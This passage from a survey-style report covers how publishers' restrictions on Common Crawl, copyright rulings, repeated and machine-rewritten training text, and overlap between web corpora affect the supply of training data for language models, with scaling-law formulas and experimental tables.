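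That group, the News/Media Alliance, found the registry inadequate. Its president complained in *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), dated April 29, that some members' requests to remove old pages had gone unmet for more than two and a half years. The registry was one of 27 links at the bottom of Common Crawl's home page, and it included no instruction to users not to use the listed sites' text. The alliance asked Common Crawl to delete publishers' pages on request and to forbid the use of its archive for AI. It attached a list of further sites that wanted to opt out. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) counted 20 publishers in the group, including CNN, NBC and USA Today.

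The alliance also questioned Common Crawl's independence. It calculated from tax filings that over 60% of the donations in 2024 came from donors with close ties to leading AI companies or data brokers. Tobitt describes the founder's family trust as the main funder but confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic have donated.

In June 2026, Digital Content Next, whose members include the Associated Press and *The New York Times*, sent Common Crawl the cease-and-desist letter mentioned earlier. It demanded that Common Crawl stop copying and sharing its members' protected content and remove what it already held. It argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so publishers should not have to ask. It also accused Common Crawl of telling some publishers that it was complying with their requests, then saying after long delays that technical costs had prevented it. Digital Content Next's lawyers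 were considering whether such statements amounted to misrepresentation.

Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, declined to comment on the letter. He had answered similar accusations in November 2025, after *The Atlantic* reported that articles from *The New York Times* and Danish publishers were still in the archive even though Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. Skrenta denied lying to publishers and said nobody had ever called the removal "instantaneous or complete". He also denied that the crawler goes behind paywalls.

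If Common Crawl deleted all of a publisher's articles, they would remain in C4, FineWeb and similar datasets, which are separate copies that developers around the world have already downloaded. The publisher would still have to pursue each of these copies, and any developer who wanted its older articles could probably find them. For articles written after the block, developers would have to crawl the site themselves or pay for a license.

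### What American courts have decided

Whether developers need permission at all is still unsettled in the United States. Much depends on fair use, the U.S. copyright rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

According to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), two California judges ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025, but one of them said such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic separately paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. These cases suggest that a developer's legal position depends partly on how it obtained its copies, which matters for anyone who takes text from behind a paywall.

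In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the fair use defense of ROSS Intelligence, a developer that had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect the court's reasoning to be tested in pending AI lawsuits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, which bear more directly on web text, were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance.

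In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counts eight new AI copyright suits that month. In one recent case, described in Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*, *The New York Times* and several regional newspapers accuse Brave, a browser and search company, of selling scraped news to AI developers. Common Crawl gives its archive away, so its situation differs from the one alleged here, but a ruling against a company that supplies data would increase the pressure on every organization that passes publishers' text to developers.

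### Scarcity in Chinese

The amount of text on the web varies widely by language. About a sixth of the world's people live in China, but Stan reports that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. The figures come from W3Techs, which counts websites, so they are only a rough guide to the amount of text.

If the shares did apply to tokens, Chinese would make up about 4 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens in the effective stock. That is about an eighth of what DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. A developer limited to Chinese would have about 1/38 as much text as one limited to English, and with the corrected exponent its data term would be about 3.8 times as large.

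Chinese developers avoid most of this penalty by also training on other languages. English text can teach a model to program or do mathematics, but it contains less about Chinese law, history and daily life, and it cannot fully replace text written by people who live in China.

Chinese speakers write far more than the open web contains. Much of their writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share data with outside developers. The shortage is therefore partly due to lack of access, which gives the companies that own the platforms an advantage. Chinese publishers have also begun to forbid AI training on their work. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance. If many Chinese developers use these datasets, the plan will ease the shortage and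 give them another common source.

### Crowding together or moving apart

Restrictions could make training sets more alike or less alike. They become more alike if developers need the same amount of text but have less to choose from. Suppose two developers each take 26 trillion tokens, or 20%, from an archive of 130 trillion. If they choose independently, about 20% of each developer's text will also be in the other's training set. If a quarter of the archive becomes unavailable, each has to use about 27% of the rest, and the overlap rises to 27%. If half becomes unavailable, the overlap rises to 40%.

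Training sets become less alike if developers replace the closed text with material their rivals can't get. Macpherson and Tumadóttir argue that AI companies are using exclusive licenses to restrict access to text that used to be more widely available. But in the example, an exclusive archive of 100 billion tokens would be only 0.4% of a developer's training set, and under 4% even if the developer trained on it ten times. Crowding is therefore probably the stronger effect when measured in tokens.

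The pages that stay open to crawlers will also differ from those that close. News publishers have a reason to block crawlers because they earn money from their articles. Companies that want chatbots to mention their products benefit from allowing crawlers, and Common Crawl warns marketers that blocking its crawler can keep their sites out of AI search. Developers who rely on open pages may therefore collect the same text, with less journalism and more promotion.

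The two effects may also apply to different developers. Large companies with licenses and private crawlers can end up with less similar training data, while universities and small companies mostly depend on public archives. If fewer good sites allow Common Crawl, and more of the pages it collects contain AI-generated text, its older snapshots become more attractive to all of them.

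## What repeated and rewritten text is worth (2023 to 2026)

A developer that runs short of new web pages can train on its existing pages several times or have a language model rewrite them. In their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition is equivalent to having three to five times as much usable text. Researchers have since measured this more carefully, though nearly always on small models.

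### The first law for repeated data

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained models on text from the C4 corpus for varying numbers of epochs. At a fixed compute budget, training on repeated data for up to about four epochs worked nearly as well as training on the same number of fresh tokens. Each epoch after that helped less.

They described this by replacing the number of training tokens in DeepMind's law with a smaller number, the effective data:

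D_eff = U × [1 + k (1 − e^(−(R−1)/k))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and k is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repeated tokens lose their value. When R is small, D_eff is close to RU, so repeated tokens are worth almost as much as new ones. As R grows, D_eff approaches U(1 + k), and further epochs add almost nothing.

Lovelace and colleagues later fitted this formula to two sets of experiments. They got a k of 23.8 for Muennighoff and colleagues' runs and 7.8 for their own, which used a different corpus and model design:

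| Epochs | Worth in fresh epochs, k = 23.8 | Worth in fresh epochs, k = 7.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| 64 | 23.1 | 8.7 |

The two fits agree fairly well up to four epochs and then diverge. With the corrected data exponent of 0.37, four epochs on a corpus give 92 to 97% of the reduction in the data term that four times as much fresh text would give.

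Muennighoff and colleagues applied a similar discount to parameters, reasoning that a model can be too large for its data. They concluded that developers with limited text should favor smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues concluded the opposite and traced the disagreement to the constants of the underlying law. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted those constants to DeepMind's published results, but the constants explained only 71% of the variance in the Muennighoff team's own 29 single-epoch runs. Constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With the new constants, the discount on parameters nearly disappeared and the formula favored larger models trained for fewer epochs.

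Another weakness of the effective-data formula is that it can't represent harm from repetition. A model trained too many times on the same text can end up with a higher loss than one trained on it once, but the formula implies that repetition is at worst useless, because D_eff can never fall below U.

### Pricing a repeated token

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each training run on repeated text with two runs of the same model on fresh text. The first used the same unique tokens only once, which shows how much the repeats helped. The second used as many fresh tokens as the repeated-text run had used in total, counting repeats, which shows how much the developer lost by not having more text.

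They measured loss in bits per byte. At four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.03 in the per-token units used so far.

One of their models, with 59 million parameters, read 25 billion unique tokens twice and finished at 1.0308 bits per byte. With 50 billion fresh tokens it reached 1.0296. From other single-epoch runs, they estimated that 46.2 billion fresh tokens would have matched the repeated run. The value of a repeated token is then:

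η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U) = (46.2 − 25) / (50 − 25) ≈ 0.85

U_eq is the matching amount of fresh text, and D counts every token read, including repeats. By this measure, a token in the second epoch was worth 85% of a fresh one. This estimate is imprecise because the loss curve is nearly flat at this point, so an error of 0.002 bits per byte would put the value anywhere between 63% and 112%.

Chai and Xiong's main experiment covered five models with 23 to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and up to 16 epochs. The average value of a second-epoch token was between 0.87 and 1.02 at every training length. Over eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter, but nothing at 5 tokens per parameter.

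### The cost of repetition

The extra loss compared with fresh text depended almost entirely on one quantity:

z = (R − 1) N / U

This is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. N includes the embedding table. Repetition therefore costs more when the model reads the text more often, when the model is larger, or when there is less unique text. Chai and Xiong fitted this formula, in bits per byte:

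extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07

A model trained for four epochs on a total of 20 tokens per parameter has five unique tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5, or 0.6, and the extra loss is about 0.01. This agrees with Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that training on the same text for four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh text. With 16 epochs and the same total, there are only 1.25 unique tokens per parameter, so z is 12 and the extra loss is about 0.29.

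Chai and Xiong also looked for the number of epochs at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one:

R_half ≈ 2.7 (D/N)^0.24

At 20 tokens per parameter this gives about 5.5 epochs, a little above the measured values of 4.0 to 5.3 for runs with 5 to 20 tokens per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter it gives 10.6 epochs, within the measured range of 10.0 to 11.8. Model size made little difference.

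The value of one half is an average over all the repeats, so the last epoch is worth less than half a fresh one. At 5.5 epochs, the 4.5 extra passes are together worth 2.25 fresh ones, so the whole run is worth 3.25 times its unique text. At 10.6 epochs, the figure is 5.8 times. Villalobos and colleagues' assumption of three to five times looks reasonable by this standard.

### A developer with half a billion tokens

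A developer with 0.5 billion unique tokens and a growing compute budget can train a larger model, train for more epochs, or do both. Chai and Xiong combined their cost formula with a law fitted to single-epoch runs to find the best split at each budget. The best model size and number of epochs both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, changed little.

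The predicted loss was lowest with 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Training that model would take 2.65 billion tokens, about 16 per parameter, and 2.6 × 10^18 operations. With a quarter of that compute, the best choice would be roughly 75 million parameters and three epochs. With more compute, the predicted loss rose however the developer divided the compute between model size and epochs. Doubling the model's size doubles z and slightly more than doubles the extra loss from repetition. By that point, the extra loss outweighs the benefit of a larger model.

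| Unique tokens | Best model size | Best number of epochs | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 164 million | 5.3 | 2.6 × 10^18 |
| 1 billion | 297 million | 5.6 | 9.9 × 10^18 |
| 1.5 billion | 361 million | 6.1 | 2.0 × 10^19 |

Doubling the text from 0.5 billion to 1 billion tokens nearly quadruples the compute the developer can use productively, because the best model size and the best number of training tokens both roughly double. The last row is less informative because 361 million parameters was the largest model size tested.

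That limit matters for large models because, in the same proportions, a trillion unique tokens would suit a model of about 300 billion parameters, some 800 times larger than any in the main experiment. Chai and Xiong also trained without weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and helps prevent overfitting, and they acknowledge that their constants may change with a different recipe. They found that treating repeated tokens as fresh when choosing the model size raised the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte up to the point of lowest loss, so knowing when to stop training matters more to a developer than choosing exactly the right model size.

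### Why studies disagree about larger models

Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, found that repetition harms larger models more. Other experiments show little effect of size, or even the reverse. Chai and Xiong argue that these studies kept different things fixed as the models grew. They ran three side experiments, with models of up to 2 billion parameters, to test this:

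| What stayed fixed | Model sizes | Result as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion unique tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | Best number of epochs fell from 15.3 to 3.6 |
| 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion | Best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 |
| 20 training tokens per parameter, half of them from a subset read eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | Extra loss fell from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte |

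The cost formula explains all three results. If the amount of unique text is fixed, z grows with the model. If the unique text grows with the model, z stays nearly constant, falling slightly because the embedding table makes up a smaller share of a large model's parameters. The top row applies to a developer that enlarges its model after running out of text, so that developer should plan for fewer epochs.

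The earlier study *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that repeated tokens become less valuable as the number of tokens per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong found that they become more valuable, and this conflict is unresolved. Chai and Xiong's trend disappeared when they inferred the values from a fitted law instead of reading them directly from measured loss curves. The training recipe may also account for part of the difference, because the earlier study tuned weight decay for each run.

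The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text and the order of the repeats. A model trained on computer code got worse after fewer epochs than one trained on books, whose loss had still not risen at 16 epochs. Training on each part of the corpus several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole corpus before starting again.

### Paying for overfitting separately

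Lovelace and colleagues used almost the same cost term as Chai and Xiong, who acknowledge the similarity. In its simplest form, their law is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (RU)^β + P (R − 1) N / U

The third term counts every token as new, even when it is repeated, and the last term adds a penalty for overfitting, so under this law repetition can help a model at first and harm it later. P is the only new constant. On 81 runs with more than one epoch, this law explained 95% of the variance in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four new constants explained 99%.

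They then used three laws to choose a model for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, and trained each one:

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, counting repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues', four constants | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

This is a stronger test than a good fit to existing runs, and their law also did best in the two other cases they tried. Training a model with 700 million parameters for five epochs took half the compute and gave a loss of 2.92, so the second half of the compute still lowered the loss.

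That seems to contradict the example in which compute beyond 2.6 × 10^18 operations did not help with half a billion tokens, but the training recipes differed. The 2.2-billion-parameter model processed only about 0.7 training tokens per parameter, while Chai and Xiong's main experiment went no lower than 5. Lovelace and colleagues also used ordinary weight decay. The point at which more compute stops helping therefore depends on the training recipe, and a developer can probably get past it with a much larger model and fewer epochs.

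Stronger weight decay postpones that point further. Raising it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, but made single-epoch training worse, so it helped only with enough repetition. With 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues' law predicts that strong weight decay starts to help at about 3 × 10^18 operations. At 10^19 operations, it lowered the loss from 3.14 to 3.01.

### Unlimited compute and fixed data

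In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues considered a developer with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. Such a developer has no compute budget to split, so the only question is how low the loss can go. They tuned the training recipe separately for each model size. Adding epochs and parameters alone led to overfitting, but much stronger weight decay largely prevented it. Chai and Xiong note that with strong weight decay and ensembling (combining the predictions of several models), loss can keep falling as models grow on the same text.

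In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues show how much training settings matter. They trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens. Its loss was 3.88 with standard weight decay and a tuned number of epochs, and fell to 3.42 when they also tuned the weight decay and learning rate.

Xu and colleagues then added masked-input regularization. In each training step, the model predicts the next tokens twice, once from the ordinary text and once from a copy in which a blank marker replaces randomly chosen tokens. They suggest that this makes it harder for the model to rely on memorized details of a passage. The reduction in loss grew from about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters to about 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion.

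To express the gain as an amount of text, Xu and colleagues needed a law for models trained to their limit on fixed data. They proposed:

L(N, U) = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

This law extends Michaud and colleagues' theory that a model learns separate skills. The constant ρ controls how sharply the limiting factor changes from parameters to text. Under this law, as under Videau and colleagues' law, more text helps a large model more than a small one. When fitted to runs with up to 300 million unique tokens, this law predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for DeepMind's formula.

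By this law, masking inputs helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, a useful but modest gain. For an unlimited model with the ordinary objective, the law predicts a loss of 3.06 with 200 million unique tokens and 2.83 with 400 million. Going from 200 million to 260 million lowers the predicted loss to about 2.97, less than half the improvement from doubling the text. Masking also requires extra compute. None of these experiments used more than 400 million unique tokens, which is less than a thousandth of an ordinary web corpus.

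### The harm from repeating a small part

Developers often repeat text unevenly. They may sample Wikipedia several times for each pass over their web pages, or unknowingly keep duplicate pages. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) found that repeating a small fraction of the training data can noticeably harm a model, and that the harm is greatest at an intermediate number of repeats.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this harm in wasted compute, using models with 34 to 344 million parameters. In every run with repetition, 90% of the training tokens came from documents used once and 10% from a smaller pool of documents used many times. They shrank the pool as they increased the number of repeats, so the total number of tokens from repeated documents stayed the same.

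The 344-million-parameter model, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, did worst when about 4.5 million tokens were used roughly 150 times each. Its loss was only a few percent higher than without repetition, but a model trained on fresh text reached the same loss with 67% of the compute. Using repeated text for a tenth of the training tokens therefore wasted about a third of the compute. Leaving those tokens out and training for a shorter time would have given up only about a tenth of it.

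Reading a large pool a few times did less harm, as did reading a tiny pool thousands of times. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that memorizing the repeated documents competes with learning patterns that apply to other text. They found the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it does not seem specific to language models. The exact compute figures are less certain because they come from a curve fitted to only six runs.

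As models grew, the most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to their size, from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest. If that trend continued, the number would be around eight for a model with 7 billion parameters. Such a model is 20 times larger than any the researchers tested, and they warn that the trend must fail eventually. But eight copies of a page is quite ordinary in web data. Nvidia estimates that one pass over FineWeb-Edu amounts to an average of 6.5 passes over its unique text.

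Duplicates are not always harmful on balance, as FineWeb's developers found when they kept the copies from different snapshots. Chai and Xiong also found that mild repetition does little harm. When half the training tokens came from a subset read twice, the extra loss was at most 0.004 bits per byte at every size they tried. For the same total, repeating many documents once was better than repeating a few documents several times.

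Kazdan, Levi and colleagues argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) that what counts as a duplicate may also change with scale. They focus on semantic duplication, in which two pages give the same information in different words. Deduplication programs miss such pages because they compare words. If large models gain little from the second version, a corpus contains less new material for them than its count of unique tokens suggests. This would also limit the value of machine-rewritten pages.

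### Having a model rewrite web pages

Strict quality filters leave a developer with little text. Su and colleagues point out that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard about 90% of their source data. Some of the discarded pages contain useful information mixed with advertisements, broken sentences or irrelevant material, and rewriting can recover that information.

*Recycling the Web* (2025) describes a typical rewriting procedure. It starts with Common Crawl pages that have passed RefinedWeb's rules but would mostly fail DCLM's stricter filter. The developer prompts a language model to write an improved version of each page, uses a filter to keep only the best results, and mixes them with the original text of DCLM-Baseline. The mixture produced better benchmark scores.

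Nemotron-CC was an early example of rewriting at the scale of a full corpus, and about 30% of it is rewritten text. Nvidia says it rephrased low-quality pages to reduce noise and produce fresh tokens. The comparisons with DCLM-Baseline described earlier do not show what rewriting contributed, because Su and colleagues also changed the filters.

*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses one small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, for the whole process of turning web pages into training text. The model first removes menus and similar clutter, then keeps the page, cuts parts of it, deletes it or rewrites it. Its training examples showed rewriting only for pages that had some educational value but would otherwise be deleted.

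They applied this model and several existing methods to the same 18 million Common Crawl pages, then trained models of three sizes on the results. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect result:

| Cleaning method | Unique tokens | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 billion | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
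| C4's rules | 5.1 billion | 13.7 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
| FineWeb's rules | 5.2 billion | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 7.0 billion | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| ReScraper | 7.4 billion | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

ReScraper beat the strongest existing method at every size, by 3.8 to 4.7% in relative terms. Yu and colleagues report that each of its operations helped, so rewriting accounts for only part of the gain.

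The table also suggests that strict filtering can hurt results in long training runs, where the smaller dataset it leaves must be repeated more often. The 400-million-parameter models each trained on 8.2 billion tokens, less than two passes over even the smallest dataset, and C4's rules gave a slightly better result than no cleaning. The largest models trained on 55.9 billion tokens, which meant 11 passes over the text left by C4's rules but only about three over the uncleaned text. At that size, C4's rules gave a result almost four points worse than no cleaning. The datasets also differ in quality, so repetition may not be the whole explanation.

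### Atlantic-CC

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) took a similar approach much further. A language model receives the raw code of a web page and a written description of what makes good training text, then either turns the page into such text or discards it. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's.

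If the extra text were equally good and a developer could train on all of it, the corrected data exponent would imply a data term 62% lower than with DCLM's tokens and 9% lower than with Nemotron-CC's. Liang tested models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters. Those trained on the new data had losses, measured in bits per byte, up to 12.9% lower than those trained on either of the other two datasets.

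Running a large language model on every page of the web would take a great deal of compute. If the rewriting model is as large as the model being trained, writing the text takes about a third as much compute as one training pass over it, not counting the compute needed to read the original pages.

Liang therefore trained a series of small programs, the largest with 68 million parameters, to imitate the language model. In 94.6% of cases, they made the same decision as the language model about whether to keep a page. Data from this method, which needs less computation, lowered the best loss by a further 5.3 to 9.1% for the two larger models. Liang used the method to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, 4.5 times as large as DCLM-Baseline.

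Developers normally use small programs of these types to classify text, not to write it, so Atlantic-CC may consist mostly of text selected from the original pages. If so, its size is better evidence that earlier filters threw away too much than that machines can write good replacements for human text.

### Known limits of rewriting

Rewriting a page can make its information easier to learn and can present it in several forms, but the new version can contain only what was on the original page and what the rewriting model learned from its training text.

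Datology AI warns that good synthetic text is difficult and potentially very expensive to produce, and that making it work for larger models and longer training runs is even harder. It says there is "no silver bullet", but claims that its own method substantially outperforms other public datasets. The company sells data curation, so it has an interest in describing the problem as hard but solvable.

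Antoine Buteau's *synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators* summarizes the experiments behind FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens. The experiments compared prompts, source texts, rewriting models and mixtures of synthetic and ordinary web text. Larger rewriting models did not produce the strongest gains, which is good news for developers with little compute, who can run a small model over many pages.

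### Effects on the demand for web text

A developer with a moderate shortage of text has much less reason to look for more if it can repeat what it has. Suppose it has 5 trillion unique tokens and plans to train on 20 trillion. By the effective-data formula, four passes would give it at least 92% of the benefit of finding another 15 trillion tokens of equal quality. New text would be worth collecting only if it were cheap or noticeably better. This estimate assumes that the formula holds for models far larger than those in the experiments, and it ignores the extra penalty for large models.

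Developers need new text again as their compute grows. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the compute that a developer could use well grew roughly with the square of its unique text, so four times the compute required about twice the unique text. Strong weight decay and masked inputs relax this limit, but Xu and colleagues' results still show a large benefit from additional text. A company that increases its compute every year can postpone the search for new text by repeating what it has, but probably not for long.

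Better selection also has limits. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between reaching the same result with less data and reaching a better final result. They find that when the training text matches what the developer wants the model to predict, no method of selecting or mixing data can improve the final result, though it can get the model there sooner. Selection can do more when the goal differs from ordinary web text, as when a developer wants high scores in mathematics.

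Rewriting makes a new crawl less urgent, because a developer can get far more usable text out of pages it already has. It also makes Common Crawl's archive more valuable, since pages that older filters rejected become worth processing. And it may open up text that developers have avoided. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model to transform user-generated content that is not on the public web and in which private information is a serious risk. If that works reliably, companies with their own platforms will have more reason to use their customers' writing.

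Some developers already combine these approaches. The Marin project, for example, collected as much text as it could and still chose to repeat the best of it. Held describes how the project gathered 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens, removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, and sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality. It then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to sample each group. Held considers some documents worth repeating many times and others useful despite their low quality.

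## How far training sets overlap and whether models err alike (2022 to 2026)

The 152 open datasets that the Marin project combined come mostly from the same few public archives, yet removing duplicates cut their total size by only about 8%. Researchers who compared other corpora found overlaps ranging from almost nothing to about half the documents. Much of this variation comes from differences in what they counted as a copy. Models that learn from the same text may also learn the same mistakes, which would make one model a poor check on another.

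### Counting identical documents

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, compared ten large training collections. They hashed each document's text and looked for hashes that appeared in more than one collection.

Half of the unique documents in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA models, also appear in C4. They overlap because RedPajama's developers included C4 as a source, not because two teams chose the same pages. C4's documents are fairly short, so they make up only about 15% of RedPajama's text. Elazar and colleagues counted 154 billion tokens in C4 and 1.02 trillion in RedPajama.

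Very few documents appeared in three or more collections. The largest such overlap was between C4, RedPajama and OSCAR, another corpus made from Common Crawl. They shared 1.68 million documents, less than 1% of each.

Exact matching misses most near copies, because changing one character in a document changes its hash. If one program keeps a page's menu and another removes it, the two versions don't match. Elazar and colleagues found no documents in common between S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, and peS2o, a cleaned version of the same collection. C4's documents made up only 0.04% of the English part of mC4, a corpus made from more Common Crawl snapshots, including C4's.

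Training sets overlap much more by web address than by identical text. C4, mC4 and OSCAR share 6.77 million addresses but only 12,854 identical texts, so the text matched for at most 0.2% of the shared addresses. Some pages had probably changed between crawls, but differences in how the text was extracted and cleaned likely explain many of the mismatches.

The collections also contain some of the same test questions. The text of about 30% of the questions in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, appears in C4, with similar shares in OSCAR and the Pile and 58% in RedPajama. Models trained on these corpora may give the same right answers because their training data included the same questions. The overlap varies widely between corpora, though. RedPajama contains the inputs for every question in COPA, a test of cause and effect, while C4 contains 0.6%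 of them. These figures are upper limits for exact copies, since the researchers checked that all parts of a question appeared in one document but not that the answer did.

### Counting near copies

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, looked for near copies in public web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. They filtered each corpus for quality, then used MinHash to find documents with an estimated similarity above 0.8, based on shared runs of five characters. They kept one document from each group of near copies.

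| Language | Corpora | Tokens before | Tokens after | Removed | Remaining text found in two or more corpora | Found in three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 7 | 301 billion | 178 billion | 41% | 30% | 14% |
| Turkish | 5 | 307 billion | 168 billion | 45% | 33% | 18% |
| Hindi | 6 | 130 billion | 76 billion | 42% | 36% | 20% |

The last two columns give the paper's counts of shared tokens as a fraction of the total after deduplication. They show far more overlap among three or more corpora than exact matching found in English.

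Alrashed and Orabona state that over 40% of tokens in the Arabic corpora are duplicated between sources. This seems too high, because their program also removed copies within a single corpus. A text that appears in three corpora, for example, accounts for at least two removed copies. Counted this way, copies between corpora make up about 88 billion of the 123 billion Arabic tokens removed, or roughly 29% of the original text. Most of the other removals were probably copies within a corpus.

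C4 and a corpus called CulturaX share over 9 billion Arabic tokens of near-duplicate text. CulturaX's developers built it partly from the multilingual version of C4, so some of this overlap is inherited, as with RedPajama.

Arabic, Turkish and Hindi also have much less web text than English, so developers have fewer pages to choose from and their datasets may overlap more. But Alrashed and Orabona note that FineWeb's developers found significant shared content between FineWeb and RefinedWeb, two English datasets.

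They propose using the overlap as a quality filter, because a page that several teams kept is more likely to be good. A model trained on Arabic text found in at least two corpora scored 0.161 on their tests, compared with 0.154 for ArabicWeb24, the best single corpus. But 94% of ArabicWeb24's documents survived the joint deduplication, so text that other teams rejected or missed can also be very good. If many developers adopted this filter, their training sets would become more alike, because it selects the pages they already have in common.

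### Why Marin removed only 8%

Marin's deduplication removed 2.33 billion of 18.71 billion documents, or about 12%, and 8% of tokens. Because 92% of tokens remained, the caption in Held's account that the pipeline "removes most tokens during deduplication" is accurate only if it means that deduplication accounts for most of the tokens removed. The next step, which deletes documents containing benchmark answers, removed only 13.66 billion more tokens.

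The 8% includes copies within a dataset, so copies between datasets account for less than that. But the share of text removed can be much smaller than the overlap between two datasets. If two datasets of equal size share half their text, deduplication removes a quarter of the total, and if they are identical, it removes half. If a small dataset lies entirely inside a very large one, deduplication removes almost nothing.

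A few large datasets dominate Marin's collection, most of them from the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia, Hugging Face and a European language project. Other parts contain code, research papers and records of AI agents at work, which are less likely to duplicate ordinary web pages. Some of the web text may also be machine rewrites, which deduplication usually misses. Held writes that many datasets are "largely duplicates", often because they come from the same sources. This is consistent with deduplication removing only 8% of the total if many of those datasets are small.

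### Corpora that a classifier can tell apart

A classifier can tell two corpora apart even when they contain many of the same pages. In another test, Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to distinguish FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. It was right 85% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, even though FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb. The classifier can succeed because educational pages make up a much larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, so an educational passage is more likely to come from FineWeb-Edu.

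Rewriting the text does not fully hide its origin. Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite passages from C4 and FineWeb, then trained classifiers to tell which dataset each rewritten passage came from. A sentence-by-sentence rewrite lowered accuracy by about four points, to 83%. Accuracy fell to 66% when they also told the model to avoid unnecessary formatting, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

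These differences, which come from filtering the same archive in different ways, also show up in the text that models generate. A classifier trained on the original corpora could identify which corpus a language model was trained on from text the model generated. Mansour and Heckel also used this method to estimate how much of a model's training text came from each source, which could help outsiders study models whose developers disclose little.

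### What developers of closed models disclose

Researchers can compare corpora directly only when developers publish them. For other models, the main new evidence is the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template for these summaries, and enforcement of the requirement began on August 2, 2026.

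Before that, disclosure was very limited. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes how OpenAI, Google and Mistral gave only brief accounts of their data with models released in 2025. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had found 39 summaries by early August 2026 and 80 by early December. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab found none.

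OpenAI states that the training data for GPT-6 Astra include text from Common Crawl, and it states the same in its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI therefore still uses this common archive even though it has its own crawler. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, names the company's crawler, ClaudeBot. In a separate notice, Anthropic says it also uses datasets that others have made openly available.

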